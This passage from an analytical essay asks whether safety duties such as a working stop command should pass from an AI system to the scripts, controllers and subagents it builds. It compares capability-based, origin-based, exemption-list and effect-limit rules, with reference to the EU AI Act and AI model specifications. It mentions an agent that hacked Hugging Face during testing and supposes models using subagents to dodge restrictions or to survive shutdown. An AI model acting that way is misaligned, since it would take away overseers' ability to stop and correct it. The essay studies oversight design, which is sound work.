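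The first premise is incomplete. Corrigibility also rules out deceiving and manipulating people, and a program with a working stop button can do both. To apply those rules, the overseer needs to know whether an artifact can choose what to tell people, which is closer to a question about agency.

The third premise assumes that the overseer can observe the property that matters. This would have been easy with the worm, because anyone who had released it on a small closed network, shut down one machine and restarted it would have seen the worm come back.

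### Artifacts that work around obstacles

Such a trial is less reassuring for a goal-directed artifact, which is the main reply to the argument. Morris foresaw that machines might falsely report that they were already infected, and he prepared a response to that one countermeasure. Once programmers had closed the flaws that the worm used, it could not look for others, and the outbreak was over within days. A program that pursued the same goal by finding new flaws would have forced them to start again after each repair.

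Current AI agents can do some of this. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions an autonomous agent that hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agent. CNA presents this as an example of how advanced models can bypass safeguards while pursuing goals people gave them.

The reply is a good reason to impose extra duties on goal-directed artifacts. It doesn't justify exempting other artifacts, because the worm did its damage without finding a new way around an obstacle. Some other rule would have to settle which artifacts need a stop test, and a measure of agency would then help the overseer decide how far to trust a successful result.

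### Four alternatives

That other rule could depend on what an artifact can do, who built it, whether it fits a listed exemption, or what its builder has caused. The table applies each approach to the five artifacts and to an AI-written worm like Morris's.

| Artifact | Capability and access | Origin | Default with exemptions | Builder's effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup script | Light duties, since it can overwrite files on one server | Bound | Exempt if it keeps older versions | The builder must not destroy the last good copy |
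| Thermostat rule | Light duties, since it controls one heater | Bound | Exempt if the heater has its own switch | The builder must leave people able to turn off the heater |
| Route planner | No duties while it only prints routes | Bound | Exempt while a person decides whether to use the route | Only the use of a route counts |
| Crane policy | Heavy duties, since it moves loads near people | Bound | Not exempt | The builder must not leave an arm blocking the stop button |
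| Language model with tools | Heavy duties, since it spends money and writes to people | Bound | Not exempt | Its orders count towards the builder's budget |
| AI-written worm | Heavy duties, if the overseer notices that it can spread | Bound | Not exempt | The builder must not release what nobody can recall |

All four approaches can cover the crane policy, which the causal definition exempts. They differ most in how they treat simple tools and in what the overseer has to find out.

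### Duties based on capability and access

An overseer can check an artifact's permissions to see much of its access, such as which servers it can write to, how much money it can spend and which machines it controls. If someone connects the route planner to driverless lorries, its permissions change, and so do the safety requirements it must meet, though its code stays the same.

However, a program may be able to do more than its permissions allow. The worm ran on thousands of other people's computers without permission. An overseer therefore also has to test for abilities that nobody granted, and a capable artifact might not reveal them in a trial.

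Artifacts with equal permissions can also differ greatly in how they behave. Suppose the backup script and the materials-ordering model both have an administrator's account on the site's servers. The script will run the same copy commands every night. The model could use the account in thousands of ways, and a supplier's message could prompt some of them. The overseer could use a measure of goal-directedness to add duties for the model, especially a measure that records how many kinds of change an artifact can adapt to. Using it to remove duties from the script would be less wise, because a wrong path in a copy command could still overwrite everything the account can reach.

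*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) considers both capability and goals. It profiles AI agents by autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality, using AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's driverless cars as examples. A profile shows differences that a single score can hide. The Morris worm, for instance, would probably rate high on autonomy but low on generality and goal complexity, so averaging the four ratings could make it look harmless.

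They also compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science, which classify the five artifacts differently. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it, which includes the thermostat rule. A 2024 definition by Masterman and colleagues covers only systems powered by language models, which excludes the crane policy. These differences are another reason not to make every duty depend on the word "agent".

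Two of their remarks about autonomy could cause problems in an inheritance rule. They suggest that agents which merely carry out predefined workflows may need little oversight, but the worm also followed a predefined procedure, and its author lost control of it. They also define autonomy as acting without external direction, and they count direction from another AI system as external. A program that carries out every command from the AI system that built it could then be rated as having no autonomy, even if no person is directing either of them. An overseer who used their scale would have to count only direction by people.

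### Duties based on origin

A rule based on origin applies to everything that an AI system builds. The overseer needs no theory of agency to apply it, and the builder cannot escape it by changing the artifact's design. The drawback is that a backup script must meet the same requirements as a language model. That is acceptable if the requirement is to respond to a stop command, but not if it is to undergo a full evaluation.

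Authorship can also be unclear. A foreman might ask an AI system for a script, rewrite half of it and run it a week later, or the system might tell the foreman what to type. If the rule applies only to programs written entirely by an AI system, one human edit exempts a program, but if it applies to any program with an AI contribution, it could soon cover nearly all software.

AI systems can contribute to a new model without writing any of its code. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and it plays a crucial role in their training. Its listed authors include several Claude models, so earlier models helped to shape later ones. An origin rule would have to specify whether that makes the later models AI-built.

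The constitution also suggests that an artifact can get safety properties from training it shares with its builder. If a Claude model starts a second Claude model as a subagent, both have learned from the constitution, so the builder doesn't have to pass anything on. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, so the overseer would still have to test the subagent. Shared training also doesn't give safety properties to a crane policy or a script that the first model writes.

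An origin rule covers so many artifacts that the overseer has to decide which to inspect first, and agency scores could be used to rank them. A poor measure does less harm when used for ranking than when used to grant exemptions, because an agent that scores too low still has a stop command before it is inspected.

### Coverage by default, with listed exemptions

A default rule also binds every artifact at first, but builders can claim any exemption on a published list. The exemptions can depend on properties that are easy to check. For example, a program might be exempt if it can reach only two named servers, cannot start other programs, and keeps every older version of the files it replaces.

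If a rule lists the agents that have safety duties, any agent left off the list has none. Listing exemptions instead means that an omission leaves a harmless tool with an unnecessary duty until somebody adds an entry. The second mistake is preferable if missing an agent is much worse than burdening a tool.

The exemptions work least well when programs are combined. The three small programs that together keep the site supplied with timber might each qualify for an exemption. Exemptions should lapse when someone connects the exempt program to another, which requires the overseer to keep track of connections.

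Builders could also design agents to fit an entry. To guard against this, the overseer could run agency tests on a sample of the programs for which builders claim each exemption. If altering a decoded plan changed what a supposedly simple controller did, the overseer would have good reason to narrow the entry. A low score shouldn't qualify a program for the list, because many of the measures can miss an agent.

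### The definition in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a definition and exclusions to determine which software it governs, and one of the exclusions refers to origin. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with some autonomy. The system infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

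Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes AI systems from simpler traditional software. It says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the definition. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. In a notice titled *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission promises to update the guidelines as new questions and use cases arise.

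The definition's reference to objectives excludes very few systems, because the Commission allows observers to deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour. MEG could provide evidence of such an objective, but it would rarely decide whether a system meets the definition. That depends mostly on whether the system infers how to generate its outputs.

The crane policy and the language model clearly qualify. The Commission's examples include a robot arm that learned to grasp objects by reinforcement learning and language models that learn to predict the next word fragment. A backup script or thermostat rule written by a person doesn't qualify, because it follows fixed human-programmed rules.

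The route planner is harder to classify. The Commission lists search and optimisation methods among the techniques that enable inference, but it excludes systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods and systems based on classical heuristics. One of its examples of the latter is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula. Hubinger and colleagues' definition would count this program as an optimizer. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a possible sign that an optimisation system is exempt, although long use doesn't make a planner easier to stop.

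The guidelines don't discuss code that an AI system wrote. Suppose the AI system on the building site wrote the backup script. The script's rules would then not be defined solely by natural persons, so on a literal reading the exclusion in recital 12 would not cover it. The Commission also describes basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of a system's life, including the building stage. A language model that drafts a script arguably does some reasoning at that stage.

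The opposing argument is stronger. A program that loses an exclusion is an AI system only if it meets the definition, and the finished script infers nothing. Any inference took place in the language model, which is a different system. The Commission also bases the decision on a system's specific architecture and functionality, which are the same whoever wrote the file. An AI-written backup script would therefore probably fall outside the Act, though its author would have to argue the point.

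A thermostat rule could be a closer case. If the AI system worked out the limits of 10 and 15 degrees from months of data on setting concrete, it derived the rule from data, which is part of what recital 12 means by inference. The Commission excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, so this rule might still be exempt. Two identical thermostats could have different legal status depending on how their temperature limits were chosen.

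This uncertainty would matter much more in an inheritance rule that copied the Act's definition and attached heavy duties to it. The Act's obligations depend on the risks of particular uses, so the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no regulatory requirements under it. The copied definition would also exempt a worm like Morris's if a person had written the rules the worm follows. An inheritance rule is meant to prevent such programs, whereas the Act isn't, since criminal law already addresses them.

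### Limits on what the builder causes

The remaining approach limits what a builder may bring about, directly or through something it has made, without classifying artifacts. Such a limit forbids setting up a delivery schedule that nobody can alter, whether or not a program carries it out. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* takes a similar approach by penalizing the loss of value that should still be achievable after shutdown.

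OpenAI has moved in this direction in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The blogger thezvi compares the new text with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds a new note that a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If the operators forbid a model to contact a certain supplier, it may not use a subagent or an email script to do so, and nobody has to decide which of the two is an agent to apply the rule.

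According to thezvi, a new section also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. A model that built a subagent to keep its work going after a shutdown would violate this. The construction example is less clear, because a builder that forgets to give the machinery a stop function isn't getting around any restriction. An inheritance rule would have to add a duty to make sure the operators can stop whatever the builder has started.

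Limits can also be numerical. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a model books a business trip to London. The model must first propose a precise framework, with a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then never exceed these limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. An overseer on the building site could set a similar budget for materials and count every order placed by anything the AI system had started, so that the builder could not get around the limit by splitting purchases among ten small programs.

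Such limits protect the operators only if the wrong person cannot waive them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, and thezvi adds that it used to be root-level. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), neither developers nor users can override root-level rules, but users can explicitly override user-level defaults. This is convenient when someone wants a model to delete old files without asking, but a hurried employee on a building site shouldn't be able to waive everyone else's ability to stop the cranes. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so an overseer couldn't rely on it alone.

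The main difficulty with limits on effects is deciding which later events count. Suppose a builder hands over the crane policy on Monday, and on Friday the crane blocks the stop button. The builder could hardly build anything if it were responsible for every consequence, but if it were responsible only for those it predicted, it would have a reason not to look for others. A workable rule would probably hold it responsible for whatever a specified set of trials would have revealed. The overseer also needs a baseline for what would otherwise have happened, because a late delivery counts as an effect of the builder only if the timber would otherwise have arrived on time. Choosing that baseline is as hard here as it was for optimization power.

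Measures of goal-directedness are still useful because trials reveal more about some artifacts than others. A few nights of trials show most of what the backup script will ever do. The language model that orders materials might behave well for a month and then find a way to split payments that no trial included. If an artifact adapts to many kinds of change, the overseer could give it a smaller budget and a shorter period before its permission expires. For example, the script's permission might last a year and the language model's a day.
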